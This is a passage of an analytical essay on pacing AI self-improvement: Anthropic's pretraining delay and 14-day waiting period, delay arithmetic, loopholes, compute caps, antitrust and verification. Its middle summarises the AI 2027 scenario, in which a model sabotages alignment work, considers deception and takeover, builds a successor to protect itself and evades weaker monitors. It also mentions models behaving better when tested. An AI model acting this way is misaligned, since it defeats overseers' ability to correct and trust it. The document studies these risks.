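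Keeping models internal could even speed up the loop, because chips that don't serve customers can run experiments. The company would lose revenue, which limits how long it could afford this. Mills describes a possible compromise in which outsiders buy products based on the strongest models without getting direct access to them. Outsiders would also find fewer faults, because an internal model is seen only by staff and whichever evaluators the company lets in, rather than by millions of users, academics, and rival companies eager to expose its flaws.

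### How a flaw could pass from one model to the next

A model can influence its successor, even without planning to, by writing the training code, producing some of the training data or grading the successor's attempts during training. For example, a grader that scores impressive reports above honest ones will train the next model to write impressive reports, and that model may then grade the one after it.

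Anthropic warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It says capable, well-aligned models might instead find safety methods people have missed, or be wise enough to stop.

Which of these happens depends partly on how much the checks catch. Suppose a fault would become *g* times as common with each generation without checks, and checks remove a share *c* of it each time. Its frequency then changes by a factor of *g*(1 − *c*) per generation, so it shrinks only if *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*g*. If *g* is 3, checks have to remove more than two-thirds. At that growth rate, a fault that starts in 0.01% of tasks practically vanishes after ten generations if checks remove 80% of it each time, but grows to about 0.6% if they remove half.

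Nobody has measured *g* for a real fault, and it could be below 1, in which case the fault would fade by itself. Both *g* and *c* would also change over time. The worst case is a fault that makes models better at hiding faults, because the checks would then remove less of it each time.

Shorter generations also leave less time to notice faults. Suppose a fault shows up at random, about once every eight weeks of use. The chance of seeing it before the next model is ready is 95% if a generation lasts 24 weeks, 63% if it lasts eight weeks and 22% if it lasts two. Heavier use would partly make up for this, since a thousand copies working in parallel expose a rare fault much sooner than one copy, but a person or program still has to recognise the fault in the logs.

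### Fewer people in the decision

A large research staff is a check on a company's leaders. Researchers can argue with a decision, refuse to carry it out, resign or go to the press. If AI does their work, a handful of executives could develop and deploy a dangerous model without needing many people to agree. Chan and colleagues count this as a loss of oversight for society as a whole. Several employees of frontier AI companies have already told Mills that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become, and some feared that profit would take priority over safety.

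A small group can also decide more quickly than a large one to stop, so concentration isn't always dangerous. But safety then depends on the judgment and motives of very few people, and much of what they know about the AI systems may come from the systems themselves.

### The choice in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario with numerical estimates by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, follows this process to a single vote. It can help readers see how the pieces could fit together, but it can't show how likely any of them is.

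OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its best models only internally. It has promised to let Britain's AI Security Institute examine models before deployment, but it defines deployment as external release, so the institute never hears about these models. By spring 2027, people need several days to double-check what a model called Agent-3 does in one day, so an older model, Agent-2, does much of the monitoring. By September, the company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Agent-3 now monitors Agent-4, although Agent-4 is much smarter. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity.

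Agent-3 then finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. But these tools sometimes give false alarms, and none of the evidence is conclusive. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, but DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind.

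In one ending of AI 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the underlying problem. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4 instead of following the company's rules. People can still read all the code, but they can't understand it. Most of the monitoring falls to Agent-2, because it is hard to justify paying more to run a model less capable than Agent-5. By 2030 the AI systems have killed almost everyone.

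In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain stops copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions the copies separately. The copies' answers contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead and regains a lead only after the US government gives it most of its American rivals' computing power. Control of the most powerful AI ends up with a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, a few of whom fantasise about taking over the world.

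The members of such a committee could agree about the evidence and still vote differently. One member might count a catastrophe as −100 and losing to China as −20. If slowing down raises the chance of losing from zero to 50%, its expected harm is 10, so it is worth doing if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points. For a member who counts losing as −80 instead, the threshold is 40 points. If DeepCent's model is just as dangerous, as it is in the story, slowing down alone would remove less of the risk.

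*AI 2027* stipulates that Agent-4 is misaligned, so the vote to continue looks more foolish to readers than it might have to the people voting. The paper favors slowing down but doesn't recommend its second ending as a plan. Isolating the copies also shows an advantage of overseeing AI, since investigators can erase a copy's memory and ask the same question again, which they can't do with a human suspect.

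The story puts OpenBrain in an unusually comfortable position. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a follow-up scenario, gives the company two American rivals only a month behind, which seems closer to the real industry. The follow-up also questions whether a misaligned model would let the company shut it down.

### Where the scenario's timeline stands

In *AI 2027*, an AI that can do all the intellectual work of AI research better than the best human arrives in August 2027. The forecasters considered this one of the likelier dates, though some of them expected it to take longer. For a while, progress seemed to fit the slower estimates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they revised that estimate to about 75%.

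Their timelines had already begun to shorten. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

METR's report on Anthropic in November changed their minds much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Before the report, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

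Being behind on benchmarks is compatible with being ahead on acceleration, because the two comparisons measure different things. But the new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, which rests mostly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. If AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up, as Tadepalli argues, the 1.7 figure is too high. Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a figure by November, so either the model or the figure is badly wrong. They published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and warned that their calculations might contain errors. In their simpler projections, the superhuman researcher arrives between July 2027 and mid-2028.

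## How much time do voluntary delays and waiting periods buy?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and would try a 14-day waiting period for new frontier models. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that postponing the run will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. They think the waiting period would delay full automation by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it in place while AI takes over research. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the forecasters think would delay full automation by about two months.

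### What Anthropic stopped

According to the passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic decided that its alignment and security weren't yet good enough to train the next generation of models. It delayed the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety incident prompted the decision.

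Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that in recent months the company had also taken dozens of technical employees off its main capabilities work and given them jobs in safeguards, security or alignment. More than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capabilities leads. If most of them stay in their new jobs, the moves could slow Anthropic's capabilities work for much longer than six weeks.

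The measures hold back different things:

| Measure | What has to wait | What can continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining delay** | Pretraining of the next model | Other research, using existing models | January 2027, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress |
| **Release pause** | General release of new frontier models | Use inside the company | When Anthropic's filters against misuse have improved |
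| **Anthropic's waiting period** | Use of a new frontier model to make future models more capable | Other uses of the new model, and all research with older models | 14 days after training |
| **Amodei's proposed law** | The same use, at every frontier company | The same | After 60 to 90 days, or later if a government agency extends the wait |

Under the 14-day waiting period, Anthropic's staff could use a new model from the first day to look for security flaws or study alignment. They could also keep using the previous model to make AI more capable. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and may lengthen it.

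Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, which The Straits Times saw as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. This is probably right, since Anthropic is waiting alone, while the law would make its American rivals wait too.

### Why six weeks of delay may gain only days

Lifland takes these estimates from the AI Futures Project's model, which simulates the loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The forecasters run it under many different assumptions, and each of their figures is the median of a wide range of results. For the waiting periods, they are:

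| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60 to 90 days** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay gains so little time because most research continues. Staff keep using the AI they already have to look for better algorithms, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given them.

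Suppose researchers get a new model six weeks late, and it would have made their research twice as fast. In those six weeks with the old model, they do what would have taken three weeks with the new one, so they end up three weeks behind. If the new model would have made research only 6% faster, they end up about 2.4 days behind. In general, getting a model *D* days late sets research back by *D* × (1 − 1/*m*) days if the model makes research *m* times as fast.

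This arithmetic is much cruder than the AI Futures Project's simulation, but it shows that two or three days would be far too low an estimate if the delayed model were a big improvement for researchers, or if every later pretraining run also started six weeks late. Lifland thinks the simulation underestimates the delay, but only slightly.

The delay might also be less of a sacrifice than it looks. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent those weeks on further training anyway. Another replied that a company using so public an announcement as cover would risk being exposed by a whistleblower. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone which reader is right, because they don't know what Anthropic would otherwise have done in November.

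### How a repeated wait adds up

A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it applies to each new model. A 14-day wait before using a model that doubles the speed of research sets research back seven days, because work continues at half the new speed during the wait. If the doubling comes from many small improvements and each has to wait 14 days, the setback is nearly 10 days.

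To see why, suppose each small improvement makes research faster by a fraction ε. Waiting *w* days for it costs about *w*ε days. When these costs are added up over many improvements, the total delay is roughly

*w* × ln(*R*),

where *R* is how many times faster research has become and ln is the natural logarithm. Research has to become about 2.7 times as fast before the delay adds up to one full waiting period, and about 7.4 times as fast before it adds up to two.

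The AI Futures Project's figures fit this pattern quite well. In both rows of the table, full automation of AI research comes roughly one waiting period late, and automation of white-collar work comes a little under or about two waiting periods late. These delays may be more reliable than the forecasters' dates, which they had to revise a lot after METR's report in November, because under the formula a delay depends on how much research speeds up in total and hardly at all on when that happens.

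In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates a larger delay but is much less impressed by it. He supposes that after recursive self-improvement takes off, there are six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add 84 days if all progress stopped during each wait, which he assumes in Anthropic's favour. If each generation doubles the speed of research and the older model keeps working during the wait, the six waits delay progress by only 42 days.

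The AI Futures Project also generously assumes that every incremental improvement has to wait. It starts the 60-to-90-day wait in January 2027, although Congress hasn't passed such a law. A later start would miss some of the speed-up and so gain less time.

### A short wait matters more when research is fast

A fixed wait has little effect when each generation of AI takes months to build. Adding 14 days to a 24-week generation makes it about 8% longer. If AI could otherwise build its successor in two weeks, the same wait would double the length of a generation, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would make it five to seven times as long.

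A wait also limits how many times a year the self-improvement loop can repeat. If each model must wait before helping to build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. This would rule out the runaway growth in the most extreme forecasts. Amodei probably meant something like this when he wrote that a waiting period would prevent self-improvement "from accelerating out of control".

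Progress could still be very fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. The paper suggests that governments might require AI companies to report how long each generation of their AI systems takes. Those figures would also show when a waiting period had started to matter.

### What a company could do with the time

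Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Amodei says the delay helped by freeing staff for the work. That is a benefit, although it is unclear from the total how many of the issues were serious.

OpenAI gained something similar when it paused internal use of its model for long tasks in July. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used the failures it had seen to design new tests, improve the model's alignment on long tasks and monitor whole sequences of actions. Its researchers knew what had gone wrong, so they could work on it directly. Extra time probably helps less when nobody has found the fault yet.

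A longer wait makes testers much more likely to find unknown faults. If a fault shows up at random about once in eight weeks of use, testers have a 2% chance of seeing it in one day, 22% in 14 days, 66% in 60 days and 80% in 90 days. A fault that appears only when a model does AI research could stay hidden throughout, because the model isn't allowed to do that work during the wait. Testers could give the model research tasks whose results the company then discards, but the tasks would have to be realistic enough to trigger the fault.

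In the wording Häggström quotes, the 14-day wait also ends regardless of what the tests find. Anthropic could decide to wait longer, and its other policies might require it to. The pretraining delay is better designed in this respect, because Amodei has promised to extend it if progress on safety and security isn't good enough by January, though Anthropic itself will judge whether it is.

A waiting period gives safety researchers a head start, because they can use the best model for 14 days while capabilities researchers use an older one. If new models help safety research as much as they help capabilities research, this could be worth more than stopping everyone's work for the same 14 days. It also answers the best argument Jakub Pachocki sees for continuing to train smarter models quickly, which is that people need powerful AI to defend against other AI. A company could use a model for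 defence throughout the waiting period, whereas delaying pretraining also delays the next model that could help with defence.

People disagree more about how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and that a moderate slowdown would help companies make those choices. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. If he is right, a delay of a few weeks or months would help mainly by giving people more time to arrange a longer slowdown.

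### How to get round a waiting period

A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Anthropic's version applies to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Amodei's proposed law to one with "significantly greater capabilities" than before. If regulators counted a 10% improvement on some index as significant, ten updates of 3% each would add up to a 34% improvement without triggering a wait.

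Regulators could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model to complete a waiting period, instead of with the previous update. In this example, the fourth update would trigger a wait, because four improvements of 3% compound to about 12.6%. Regulators would still need an index that companies couldn't easily game, because a model could improve enormously at AI research while its average score across many subjects barely changed.

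A company might also get around the wait by distilling the new model, which means training a smaller model to imitate it, and keeping the smaller model just below the level that counts as a frontier model. The smaller model could start helping with research immediately, and if it was nearly as good at that work, the wait would delay research very little. Suppose the full model would make research twice as fast and the smaller one made it 1.8 times as fast. A 14-day wait would then set research back by less than a day and a half, instead of seven days without the smaller model. A stricter rule could make every model trained on the new model's output wait too.

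Companies could also use the timing to evade the waiting period. The 14 days start after training, but a company decides when training has finished, and its staff might use partly trained versions before then, as Anthropic used to allow. A company could also run the waiting period alongside checks it had already planned. If those checks kept the model from researchers for 10 days, the waiting period would add only four days.

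Even an honest company would have trouble deciding which research to stop. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* gives two examples of safety progress that was closely tied to general AI progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgments of its answers, advanced alignment and was also essential to the first AI assistants. Advances in reasoning models made it possible to monitor AI by reading its written reasoning. A researcher who used a new model to improve either technique could reasonably call the work safety research, although it might also make the next model more capable.

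There is no evidence that Anthropic plans to do any of this, and a company that wanted to evade a waiting period could have chosen not to volunteer for one. These loopholes matter more for a compulsory wait, which would also cover companies that didn't want it. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company was using them, for example by looking at which models its researchers used and when.

### The case for acting alone

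If Lifland's estimates are right, Anthropic's measures don't shrink its lead by much. A pretraining delay that sets research back by a few days can't give a rival a six-week advantage in research, although it may still reduce Anthropic's sales by making its next model late. Amodei's description of the delay as very substantial therefore seems more accurate for the race to sell models than for the race to automate research.

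Investors didn't seem alarmed either. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, because investors may have been reacting to other news or may have expected worse. But it counts against the idea that slowing down always lowers a company's share price.

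Trying a 14-day wait also gives Anthropic practice, since it will learn which teams the wait held up, how researchers tried to work around it and whether anyone used the time well. Lifland values the experiment partly for this reason, and calls the commitment "non-negligible". Anthropic's example could also influence rivals, in line with Amodei's idea of a "race to the top". But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the commitment has to be convincing, and Anthropic's may not be, because it can end the experiment whenever it likes.

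The signs from rivals are mixed so far. OpenAI had already held back a model that autumn because of safety problems. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed the leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

The world may gain less time than Anthropic gives up. If a rival is one week behind and doesn't wait, a two-week delay at Anthropic postpones the first fully automated AI research by only one week. If the rival is level with Anthropic, the delay doesn't postpone it at all. Anthropic warned in June, for similar reasons, that a company pausing alone could lose its lead to whoever continued.

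### Should a company stop completely, even alone?

Häggström thinks Anthropic should slow down without waiting for competitors to do the same, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where he thought the only safe thing was to stop. He had taken Amodei to be proposing to slow down to about 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14 days, he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure.

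This is one side of a debate over "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, opposed the idea in November. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote replies supporting it.

Amodei rejects stopping, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he and Häggström partly agree about what a company should do if it can't build AI safely, but disagree about whether Anthropic can.

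A reader of StanislavKrym's post used numbers to illustrate the argument against Anthropic stopping alone. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic stops and the others carry on, the chance falls to 60%, so stopping makes everyone less safe. Someone who believes these figures can think that AI is extremely dangerous and still want Anthropic to continue.

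But this comparison assumes that Anthropic would otherwise win and that stopping wouldn't change what anyone else did. If Anthropic has only an even chance of winning, continuing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome. Suppose that stopping might shock governments and rivals into a joint slowdown, which would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%. Stopping is then the better choice if it has more than a one-third chance of causing the slowdown. If Anthropic were certain to win by continuing, that chance would have to be more than two-thirds.

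Nobody knows these probabilities, but the example shows why the two sides can agree about the danger and still reach opposite conclusions. Supporters of SURA expect that a leading company's decision to stop would change the politics of AI, while their opponents expect it would get brief press coverage as researchers and customers moved to a rival. Executives also have an interest in believing that the world is safer with their own company in the lead, which is a reason to be suspicious of the 80% and 60% figures when they come from inside a company.

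A 14-day wait is weak evidence of what a complete stop would do. It risks very little of Anthropic's lead, so it could be worth trying even if stopping would be a mistake. For the same reason, rivals and governments can easily ignore it.

### What OpenAI says it would hold back

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Scaling means training AI with more and more computing power, which he considers the main driver of progress. This promise is broader than a waiting period because it could stop a company from building a stronger model at all. It is also much vaguer, because the essay doesn't specify what level of danger would make OpenAI hold back or for how long, so OpenAI would judge what is needed.

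Pachocki doesn't think this would be enough. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, but only until there are shared safety standards that developers must meet before they continue. He suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce the standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

In the same essay, he says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. But he doesn't think the research community should collectively speed up AI research greatly, especially in the short term. He faces the dilemma from the payoff tables, because he thinks companies should slow down but also thinks a company that doesn't pursue self-improvement will fall behind.

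Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's essay and published its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday on the same day as the essay. Pachocki may have been entirely sincere, and OpenAI did shelve its next planned release later that month. But its research was still getting more automated while he, its chief scientist, was calling for extreme caution.

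Amodei thinks companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, but so far he has committed his own company to 14 days.

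## What would let rivals slow down together?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help make it possible to slow AI down. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They want the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

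The signatories diagnose the problem much as the game theorists do. Each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down at once. Stan (2026) noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories wanted the option to slow down later and weren't asking anyone to do so immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, which was easy because it requires nothing of a company until somebody builds the tools and proposes to use them.

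It may still help, because restraint in a stag hunt depends on confidence in one's rivals. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Each company now knows that senior people at its rivals are worried, and that its rivals know its own senior people are worried too. Schulman also wants companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved.

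People who favour pacing don't agree on what it would involve. The policy writer Anton Leicht compares it to flattening a curve, with development going faster when people are comfortable with security and slower when they aren't. But he warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that if nobody works out how to enforce this, policymakers will eventually turn to a flawed version.

### Amodei's three steps

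Amodei proposed a three-step plan in September. First, every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Second, the companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. A company can take the first step alone, but the second requires all the frontier companies in democracies, and the third requires a deal with China. The steps don't have to happen in that order.

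Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time to improve alignment. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

In November he turned the second step into an outline for a US law. According to the passages Lifland quotes, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test the model. The government could block training, internal use or release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The June executive order did not create a check that could block internal use before it began.

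Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks liability alone can't give companies the right incentives.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators check that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. They don't impose limits themselves, but if two rivals both promised to stop a certain kind of training, evaluators at each could look at which jobs were running and talk to the staff. To cheat, a company would have to hide the work from people in the same office and get its employees to help.

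Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Dave Karpf, who writes about technology companies, thinks the comparison fails. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while no similar penalties back the evaluators. METR's work at Anthropic illustrates the problem, since the company could decline METR's requests and redact METR's report.

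Whether evaluators need penalties to back up their reports depends on which game the companies are playing. In a stag hunt, reliable information about rivals could be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by cheating whatever its rival does, and evaluators can only report the cheating. Their reports would still let the rival respond quickly, and quick responses sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Karpf's objection is strongest if one company thinks it can win before anyone has time to respond.

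### Blocking models until the safeguards are ready

A second approach is to forbid a company to train or deploy a model above some level of capability until its safeguards are good enough. The companies' own policies have worked roughly like this, but here an outsider would make the decision. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) describes a popular version in which the company has to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

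A company could cheat by keeping a model off the list, testing it half-heartedly, or doing the important work with partly trained versions. Auditors would therefore need to know about every large training run and do some of the testing themselves. The model could also make the results misleading by behaving better when it detects signs of a test.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this approach, although it would start with a different one. It calls a well-run limit on risk the ideal, and gives the example of a rule that a company must not create more than a 1% existential risk per month. Under such a rule, a company with a strong safety case could continue at full speed, and the world would have capable AI for longer to help with safety research. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times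 less efficient, because this would lower each company's risk score. A limit on computing power gives them no such reason, since it slows careful and careless companies alike.

In the same example, auditors applying the rule would have to distinguish a company with a 1% monthly risk from one with a 3% monthly risk, which nobody today could do reliably. The difference matters because a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year, and a 3% monthly risk to about 31%.

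### Capping the computing power spent on research

The third approach limits the inputs to AI research rather than judging its outputs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose what they use their chips for, that independent auditors verify the disclosures, and that companies then move computing power out of research that makes AI more capable.

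A company would start by logging every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what type of chip, for how long, and whether the results feed into training. It would convert the hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more computation per hour. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs into categories. Any job that makes AI more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. Coding agents that help with this research would count too. The company would then publish the share of computing that went to each category.

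In an illustrative disclosure, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. After the reallocation, capabilities research falls to 19%, while serving customers rises to 51% and other research to 11%. Unlike in a complete halt, the company keeps using its chips and earning money from them.

Auditors could catch some hidden work by comparing the computing time a company has available with the time it logs. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logs account for only 65 million, the auditors can ask what happened to the other 7 million. The company might claim that those chips were idle, but auditors could check this against its electricity use, since working chips use much more power. Chips rented in somebody else's name would be harder to find, and so would capabilities research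 labeled as safety work.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on research compute starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They published quickly and aren't very confident in any detail. Tadepalli's formula for research progress suggests that cutting research compute from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the pace if labour stayed the same. The slowdown would be larger in practice, because AI agents supply much of the labour and the chips they run on count towards the cap. It would be much smaller if labour could easily substitute for compute.

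A percentage cap also loosens as a company buys chips. If its stock grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's total, 15% of its stock after about 15 months would equal 64% of its original stock. Westover suggests a stricter cap, fixed at 10% of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026, or even at zero.

### Thresholds or caps?

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about which of these approaches is more promising. Amodei favours blocking models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities, while the AI Futures Project, where Lifland and Larsen work, favours caps for now.

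Westover mainly argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Safety cases would therefore rest on debatable judgments, made under great pressure to continue. Companies would probably keep doing dangerous things, but with official approval. Regulators might also favour some companies over others for reasons unrelated to safety, which would be hard to prove.

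Westover then imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, and argues that blocking only the models it flagged would still be a mistake. A spy could steal the recipe for a model that the company had decided not to deploy or even build. Waiting until the last moment to stop is also a bad idea, even when the danger is clear, because stopping may take longer than expected. And companies would have a reason to avoid releasing models or giving them hacking tests in which they might misbehave, so everyone else would know less about what the models can do.

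A promise to stop later is also hard for rivals to believe. Slowing down now is more convincing because rivals can see what the company gives up. This fits the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a company's restraint slows its rivals only if they believe in it. Slowing down now also leaves more time to negotiate with other countries.

The events of 2026 mostly support Westover's view of measurement. Anthropic's gate missed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour, and the company and METR disagreed about its threshold for automated research. But a cap needs judgment too. Larsen and Dean admit they can't define capabilities research precisely, and techniques like reinforcement learning from human feedback make models both safer and more useful.

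Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest a rule that wouldn't require auditors to decide what counted as safety research. Companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, so they would be reluctant to give away their best capabilities research by labelling it as safety. The weakness is that careless developers abroad could read whatever was published, including any capabilities research that companies had passed off as safety research.

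A cap seems better suited to the present, when counting chip-hours is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It is a poor permanent rule, because it would keep slowing a company that had found a reliably safe method. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues therefore recommend starting with simple limits and moving towards limits on risk as testing improves. Lifland also supports giving the government the power to block individual models alongside a cap, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

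### Why companies can't simply agree

In the US, antitrust law could stop companies from agreeing among themselves to wait, without the government. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they sell. If three AI companies agreed to hold back their next models for six weeks, customers would wait longer for better AI, and each company could keep selling its old model at a good profit without worrying that a rival was about to overtake it.

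A joint delay may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to unsafe work, but the court rejected this justification. An AI company would be making a similar argument if it defended a joint delay by saying that competition makes AI unsafe.

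A company can legally slow down by itself, as Anthropic did, and rivals can usually share safety research. The legal risk grows as they move from common standards to promises about when to train or release a model. Amodei says that some of the coordination that would matter most is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Congress could exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust law. It could also impose the same wait on every company by law, so the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

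*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a different way to structure safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could let a few very rich companies agree on how much to compete. A narrow exemption would be harder to abuse if it covered only named safety measures, expired after a year or two and required officials to attend the talks, and a compulsory rule would avoid the problem.

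### How one country could check another

No court can make the US and China keep a promise to each other, so each would want to check that the other was keeping it. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has only one purpose, so a state that finds one has learned most of what it needs to know. A data centre with 100,000 chips is also large. It needs 150 megawatts if each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, and satellites can see its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so sales records give a second estimate of the number of chips, though smuggling makes it less reliable.

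Observers can use these clues to estimate how much computing a country can do, but not what it is for. The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to recognise because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks much like serving customers. A developer could also spread training over several sites.

Hiding a training run gets easier as algorithms improve. If their efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years. A better algorithm is even easier to hide, because it fits on a memory stick.

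Inspectors would therefore have to look inside the data centres, perhaps using logs like those Larsen and Dean propose. Both governments would worry that the inspectors were stealing secrets. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends using lessons from decades of arms control to design checks that work between rivals who don't trust each other. It also calls for the United Nations to start a process on verification before the next major leap in capability, and for a body broader than any one coalition to have authority over the most dangerous systems. Such a body would have more legitimacy than a coalition of democracies, but it could take years to set up, and some forecasters expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

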